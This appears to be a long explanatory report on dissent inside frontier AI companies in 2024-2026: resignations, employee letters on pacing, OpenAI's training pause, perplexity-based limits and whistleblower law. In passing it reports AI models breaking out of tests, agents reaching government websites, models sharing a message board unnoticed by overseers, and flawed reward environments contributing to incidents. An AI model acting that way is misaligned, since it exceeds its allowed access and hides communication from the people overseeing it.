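Altman replied the day the essay appeared, agreeing with the need for pacing and promising evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply. Lau and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments.

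Within about a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Their proposed class action accuses the companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had made such an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Altman's public answer to Amodei might help them, but the specific thing he promised to match was access for evaluators, which does not limit output.

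The suit exposes a difficulty for critics who want a joint slowdown. A company that refuses to slow down alone can also cite legal advice against slowing down together with its competitors. Amodei foresaw part of this when he wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Critics leave a company less of an excuse when they ask for a measure it can take by itself.

Then, on 25 September, OpenAI unilaterally paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause was much closer to what Coxon had suggested than anything in Amodei's essay was.

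### How much did Coxon change?

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because Coxon did mention a temporary ban. But he wrote only that the solution "may require" one, which makes his request hard to compare with later events. Readers could easily credit him for almost any slowdown.

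In early June, three months before Coxon left, Anthropic had already published its view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Not everyone believed the company. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

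By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed the July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took the phrase for the title of his essay and for his plan. By the end of July, Altman had also spoken of a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In his September reply, he said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

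Four days is also a short time to design a scheme for embedded evaluators and get a company to commit to it, so Anthropic probably had much of it ready. There is little sign that Coxon's thread supplied the content of Amodei's statement, but it may have affected when he published it and how many people paid attention. The thread may also have made a vaguer statement harder to defend, because his own alignment lead was saying publicly that there was no plan.

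OpenAI's pause looks more like a change of plan. Nolan reports that on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models seventeen days after Coxon's resignation, but much happened in between. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models on 17 September. It later emerged that its agents had reached American and Australian government websites.

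Those incidents explain the pause better than the resignation does. They gave OpenAI a technical reason to stop and a legal reason to worry. They also involved OpenAI's own models, whereas Coxon had just left a different company. Before he resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI had each responded to earlier incidents by taking steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done. Outside observers were also growing more alarmed. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more worried on learning that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months before anyone noticed.

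The planned stock market listings are harder to weigh, because they could push a company toward a slowdown or away from one. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion but had fallen behind its timetable. A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible, and a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead. This is partly why Karpf, who grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere, doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. But investors at those prices are paying for rapid growth, and pausing training puts some of that growth at risk. The listings therefore give a reason to doubt promises that require little of a company, such as a general endorsement of pacing, but are less useful for explaining why OpenAI held back a finished model.

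Some of the changes have lasted. In his November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Coxon had not persuaded him to support a ban. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. OpenAI's decision about Astra applied to one version of one model, and a company can release a successor whenever it judges the successor safe enough.

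### Who is left afterwards

A common objection to resigning is that it leaves the company to people who worry less, much as the Nigerian railways kept their least demanding customers. OpenAI in 2024 is the best test among AI companies, and what happened there supports the objection fairly well. After Leike left, the co-founder John Schulman took over scientific leadership of alignment, and in August he left for Anthropic too. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had gone. His figure is a critic's estimate and doesn't count later recruits, but the people he named had left.

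Yet in 2026 OpenAI still had the two employees who warned about weak monitoring, and its executives overruled them. Keeping more employees who objected would have helped only if their numbers, or the threat of their leaving together, had changed the executives' decision.

The loss also depends on what the person worked on. Sharma had built defences against dangerous uses of Claude, and Anthropic had to find someone else to do that. Coxon had helped make models more capable. If his departure slowed anything directly, it slowed the work he thought was going too fast, though Anthropic could presumably replace one pretraining researcher without much delay.

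A competitor gains some of what a company loses when a researcher resigns. Leike and Schulman took their skills to Anthropic, and if Amodei is right about recruitment, their choice also pressed OpenAI to treat safety staff better. That pressure lasts only while researchers see one company as clearly more responsible than another. Coxon, who had worked at both, did not recommend either. Hubinger and Marks, who did the most to make his warning credible, had stayed at Anthropic and could speak about its current plans with an authority he was already losing.

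## Joint letters by current employees

Hubinger and Marks each backed Coxon under their own name, and both are senior enough to be hard to replace. A junior researcher with the same view takes a greater risk by voicing it alone. In a joint letter, the risk to each person falls as more people sign, because a company can quietly dismiss one critic but not several hundred. The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023 had that protection. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had only thirteen signers, and several of them stayed anonymous.

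A published list also shows colleagues how many others agree. Suppose 300 researchers at a company are worried, and each would speak up if 100 others did. If none of them knows about the rest, all 300 keep quiet, and each may mistake the others' silence for contentment. An organiser can solve this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them together. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the largest such letter, in July 2026. He wrote on the statement's website that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it.

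Joint letters have a weaker text because everyone who signs has to accept the whole letter. The organisers must settle for a request that their most cautious signers will accept.

### The letter on the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their own leaders to support Anthropic and refuse the same uses, as Silberling (2026) reported in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*. The letter later had nearly a thousand signers, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

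"We Will Not Be Divided" was signed by employees of the companies most likely to take the Pentagon work that Anthropic refused. If one of those companies took the work, Anthropic's refusal would have little effect on the Pentagon. The letter's request was also specific enough for anyone to check whether it was met.

The early evidence is discouraging for the signers, who wanted the companies to unite in refusing. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and TechRadar noted reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Those talks don't prove that the companies' leaders ignored their staff, since a company can negotiate and still insist on limits.

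### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

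The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the press missed this, including ABC7, which carried a CNN story as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) described the request more accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

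The text doesn't name a particular tool, government agency or deadline. It doesn't commit the signers' employers to anything or specify what conditions should trigger a slowdown. It also doesn't mention human extinction, which some of the signers fear.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended these omissions as necessary to get so many signatures. He argued that people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could still agree to prepare, and that "pacing" put off fewer of them than "pause" or "shutdown" would have. Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of tests, while signers could privately take it to mean the end of humanity. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates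 out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

Which of them is right depends on what officials most needed to learn. A long list of names was good evidence that worry was widespread inside the companies, but officials learned little from it about how bad the signers thought things could get. Coxon and Hubinger put that bluntly only six weeks later.

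### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324. The table uses Andrew Trask's tally from the evening of 28 July, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Some senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
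| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |

The percentages are rough because Trask searched the web page for company names and took staff numbers from LinkedIn, which also counts people who don't do research. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI's absence conspicuous.

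Almost half of the first day's signatures came from Anthropic employees. They may have been more worried than others, but they also risked less, because their chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the statement. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than those of people whose employers had not already approved the text. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, with the qualification that the need to pace AI would arise "at some point in the future".

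### Whether it is still opposition

A letter is hardly opposition to a chief executive who signs it. Critics quickly said so, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints. Some suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Others asked why the companies wanted the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

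The signers answered by pointing to competition. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down together but each would lose by slowing down alone. This is a fair reason for a company not to halt by itself, but a weaker excuse for not preparing. Schulman wrote that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

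The statement was closer to loyal opposition when judged against government policy. Its signers accepted the federal government's authority and wanted it to lead the effort, but asked it to prepare for a slowdown while the president was promising not to hinder the industry.

Some employees also criticised the race in comments beside their signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it "deadly" and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, thought the world might soon urgently need a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the same statement, which probably made such remarks safer to make. But it also made the statement less useful for putting pressure on him, since he had already agreed to everything in it.

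A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and that this one would fail because it tried to change government policy. The Pentagon letter suggests that addressing managers isn't enough. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but the July signers made no threat and were only about a tenth of the staff even at Anthropic.

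### The government's response

One member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, endorsed the letter on 4 August. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which is more than the signers had asked for.

The White House does not seem to have answered the letter directly, but in September it took two steps that overlap with the request. It agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. It also produced the voluntary safety accord with technology executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Altman, the companies agreed under it to establish safety standards and best practices.

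A hotline could be useful in a future pacing agreement, because governments would need a quick way to tell each other that something had gone wrong. But it can't slow development or verify that anyone else has slowed down. Both steps also came after a summer of break-outs that would have worried officials even without the letter, so the signers can claim only a small part of the credit.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

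Some of the signers later worked on a pacing tool. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

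Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

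Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Loss after pretraining tracks a model's general ability at that point. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although competitors could see from them where the company stood.

A faster fall in pretraining loss made the case for limits more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would have needed more than two years at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.05 below its lowest loss, but would need about four months at the new rate.

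On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or how a company that broke the rules would be held to account. Without a figure for the first limit, nobody can yet accuse OpenAI of exceeding it.

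### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) is a sympathetic critic of this proposal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss.

Four days earlier, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) had called on Anthropic to publish its scores and explain any disagreement with the metric. Kaplan did both, but a competitor's example probably influenced him more than an outside critic's request, since he described his disclosure as a response in kind to Pachocki's.

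Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and so looked more advanced, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

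He also warned that companies could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they might have to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones.

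Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

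The two scientists disagree less than this list of objections suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and he never proposed using it alone. They still need to know how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds at the frontier companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

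Larsen and colleagues think even a limit this leaky would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that, while companies waited, researchers could keep finding better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods, a restriction that neither Altman and Brockman nor the July signers had asked for.

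## Exit agreements that barred criticism

Jacob Coxon and Zoë Hitzig could criticise their employers in public as soon as they resigned, but most people who left OpenAI before May 2024 could not. The company asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract promising not to criticise it. If they refused, it threatened their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. It also forbade them to mention the agreement, so outsiders could not know why they kept quiet.

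### How the terms worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms in two articles that month. Many OpenAI employees earned more in equity than in salary. They held profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits, and they could sell these only at tender offers, occasional sales that OpenAI organised. A typical employee met the terms in this order:

1. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and nobody Piper interviewed had given the line much thought.
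2. When they left, OpenAI presented a much longer contract as the release. It included a ban on disparaging the company, with no end date.
3. The same contract obliged them to keep its terms secret for ever. Even admitting that it existed was a breach.
4. In two cases that Piper examined, the offer expired after seven days. OpenAI told one person who wanted another week to review the papers that it required a signature within seven.
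5. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, and so could anyone who signed and later broke the terms.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. The ban covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and anyone who broke it became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. A cautious person could reasonably fear that a critical blog post would ruin them financially.

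After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his units and instead told him it could prevent him from selling them, according to the extracts from Piper's second article in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024). Units he could never sell would have been worth little to him, but OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had taken nothing away.

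The contract might not have held up in court, because each side normally has to give something for a contract to be valid, and OpenAI was offering people with vested units only what they already owned. The threat could still work without a lawsuit, because few of them would want to fight a company worth about $80 billion that also decided whether they could sell. OpenAI offered more to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it fired in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), Aschenbrenner was about to earn equity worth nearly $1 million when he lost his job, and he could have had it by signing, but he refused.

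### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. The following year he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He later told The New York Times that Altman had claimed to agree but that little had changed. In April 2024 he resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity, and he told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, refusing would have left the family with at most about $350,000.

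Soon afterwards he wrote on an online forum that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. By refusing, he kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

Coxon gave up pay he had not yet earned when he left Anthropic before his shares vested, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose pay for work he had already done. OpenAI restored Kokotajlo's equity after the policy became public, according to his lawyer, Lawrence Lessig.

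### Altman's apology and the release memo

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Willison reproduced its central passage, which describes the lifelong ban, the secrecy and the threat to equity. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

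On 22 May Piper published the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that stated the threat plainly, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed company papers dated 10 April 2023 that let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know.

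His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI's conduct after its executives noticed the problem is harder to excuse. Kwon told staff in May that his team had caught it about a month earlier, but Piper found exit papers with similar terms dated 29 April.

OpenAI then went much further than Altman's first apology, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. It also gave up enforcing a clause against recruiting its employees. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the former employee. Piper counted Sutskever's among these, and thought the Anthropic founders' agreements were probably mutual too.

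The wording of the memo varied. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, quoted a version in which OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because intentions can change. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received a release from the ban on criticism, but his email did not mention the secrecy clause. He worried that this clause still barred him from telling anyone about the release, so he asked OpenAI for permission before he did. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research and another former employee, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

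OpenAI also kept control of the tender offers. It said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change, but it stopped short of promising this. But according to thezvi, CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million worth of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

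### The list of people free to speak

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out who was still bound by non-disparagement agreements. The idea came from warrant canaries, notices on company websites stating that the company has never received a secret government demand for its users' data. If a demand arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can infer why. Similarly, the list invited former OpenAI staff to declare that they were free to criticise the company.

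The organisers estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, and only five had publicly reported being released from it. The organisers worried most about people who now evaluated or regulated AI companies, such as Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. Being on the list did not prove that someone had signed. Several people wrote in to say that they never had, and the organisers corrected the post.

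A former employee's silence was very weak evidence that they were still bound by an exit agreement, because most people who were free to speak stayed silent too. Suppose OpenAI had released 480 of 500 former employees and left 20 bound. If only five of the 480 announced their release, about 4 per cent of the silent people would be bound, the same share as in the whole group. If nine in ten announced it, the share would be 29 per cent, and silence would be some reason to suspect that a person was bound.

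Piper gave better evidence in a comment on the post. She wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had already been speaking to had all told her of their release, and that many others had since confirmed theirs. The only people she knew of who had signed after 2019 and received no email were those with mutual agreements. Some people who left earlier had received no email, but OpenAI released them when they asked. She also thought OpenAI would gain little by secretly leaving people out and would find it hard to hide. Her account makes a wide release very likely, although we can't tell from it whether everyone in a sensitive post was released.

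### Anthropic's own agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He relied on private information and knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had decided this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed the terms could say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

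McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee answered that his had been perfectly clear that he could not mention it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. Other commenters asked why the company had waited for Habryka instead of speaking up when the news about OpenAI broke, and whether it would still enforce the terms against criticism unrelated to safety. Anthropic released the former employee from his whole agreement, but that did not settle the matter for everyone else.

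A commenter who had founded a company defended Anthropic, arguing that such clauses are standard in severance agreements and that someone who refuses usually gives up a few weeks' or months' extra pay. This is an important difference from OpenAI, whose former staff stood to lose money they had already earned. But the secrecy had a similar effect at both companies, because outsiders couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet. Anthropic began its clean-up ten days after Piper published OpenAI's documents, which suggests that the OpenAI scandal prompted it.

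### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism through vested equity.
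2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI staff, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Nanda, the only current employee of either company to sign by name, said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the demands applied to every company. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Some readers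 found the letter short on specifics, which Platformer discussed in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024).

The request to protect people who publish confidential information caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose such information. He argued that companies let their employees talk freely about the dangers of AI because those employees kept secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they expected leaks. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues who knew she might delay a launch still included her in discussions about it because they trusted her to be reasonable. Hilton answered that an employee who sees a company break a safety commitment may have nobody to tell except the company itself.

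Achiam overstated what the signers wanted. They accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, so a company could limit disclosures by creating one. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and in practice it would often be the employee already convinced of the danger. Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought this one went too far. He preferred that people leak only in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though he wanted companies to promise at least not to sue or blacklist them.

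Companies have adopted the principles unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic have removed non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements, and OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity. Before the letter appeared, OpenAI had announced its changes and Anthropic had begun making its own.

Both companies' anonymous reporting lines also predate the letter. They lead to people inside the company, whereas the signers had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation. California has since written some protection into law.

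It is easier to find employees criticizing their companies openly, as OpenAI staff did in signed comments on the July 2026 letter, than to find companies promising to allow it. The protection for disclosing confidential information remains the furthest from being met. OpenAI told NPR that it fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang over their handling of sensitive information, a reason they dispute. So even by the company's account, a safety researcher can lose their job over what they share.

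### Why OpenAI gave way

Kokotajlo and Piper had objected to particular clauses, and OpenAI withdrew them within a week of the first article, an unusually clear result for a campaign by AI critics. Judging by Kwon's message, some change was already coming, so the critics may not deserve all the credit. But OpenAI was still using similar terms at the end of April, and on 18 May Altman offered former staff only individual help with their old agreements. The company announced a general release after Piper published the documents.

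Leike's resignation and a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson over a ChatGPT voice embarrassed OpenAI in the same month. These events may have made the company more eager to end one of its scandals, but neither would have given it the idea of releasing hundreds of people from a contract. The change also seems to have lasted, since Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company in September 2026 of racing recklessly.

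The critics had unusually good evidence because anyone could read the contract and see who had signed it, whereas disputes over whether a model is safe depend on forecasts. Altman could hardly defend the threat, and he had said publicly that OpenAI should meet a higher standard than other companies.

Sympathy also spread well beyond people who fear AI. Employees in Silicon Valley regard vested equity as their own property, and everyone still working at OpenAI would leave one day. One employee wrote on the company's internal chat that his trust in its leaders had been "completely broken". OpenAI needed to keep such people. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's equity, so it could reassure them by giving up the threat to do so, without losing money or delaying a model.

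OpenAI also kept its confidentiality agreements. Barnes wrote that the non-disparagement clause had hardly affected her own decisions, and that confidentiality and AI companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. A company could, for example, stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless, but may still be unable to publish confidential test results as proof.

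## What whistleblower law covers

Employees who share confidential test results outside the company need legal protection. Most U.S. whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI safety staff involve no illegal act. The Right to Warn letter made this complaint in 2024, and lawmakers have since addressed it only partly.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, but protects their warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a rule. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry at a time, often after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after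 the 2008 financial crisis. The San Francisco Public Press compared AI with aviation, car manufacturing and the railways, and found that workers in those three industries can report hazards that break no law.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York's also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

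In 2026, for example, two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring. Testing a powerful model internally without watching it closely may be reckless, but the employees might have struggled to name a law that the practice broke.

### The rules compared

The table covers two sets of California rules, a federal proposal and the European Union's rules. The SB 53 column follows the statute as published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), and the federal column follows the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, with the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states apply through their own laws.

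| | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Not law | Cover AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees | "Covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and some others |
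| Which reports count | Suspected violations of any law, including SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |
| Who may receive them | Government agencies, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and people at the company with power to act | The company's channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases |
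| Remedy | Damages, court orders and legal fees; a fine of up to $10,000 | The same | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Burden of proof | Shifts to the employer once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment | The same | The same | Shifts to the employer once the employee shows a report and a later harm |

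The burden of proof matters because an employer rarely admits that it dismissed someone for reporting a danger. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer two weeks after she reports a danger and says it was already cutting staff. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report was probably one of the reasons. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway, and she does not have to prove that the cuts were a pretext.

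### SB 53 and its late amendments

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, though others have very likely crossed it with newer models.

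The law's main novelty is that some employees can report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

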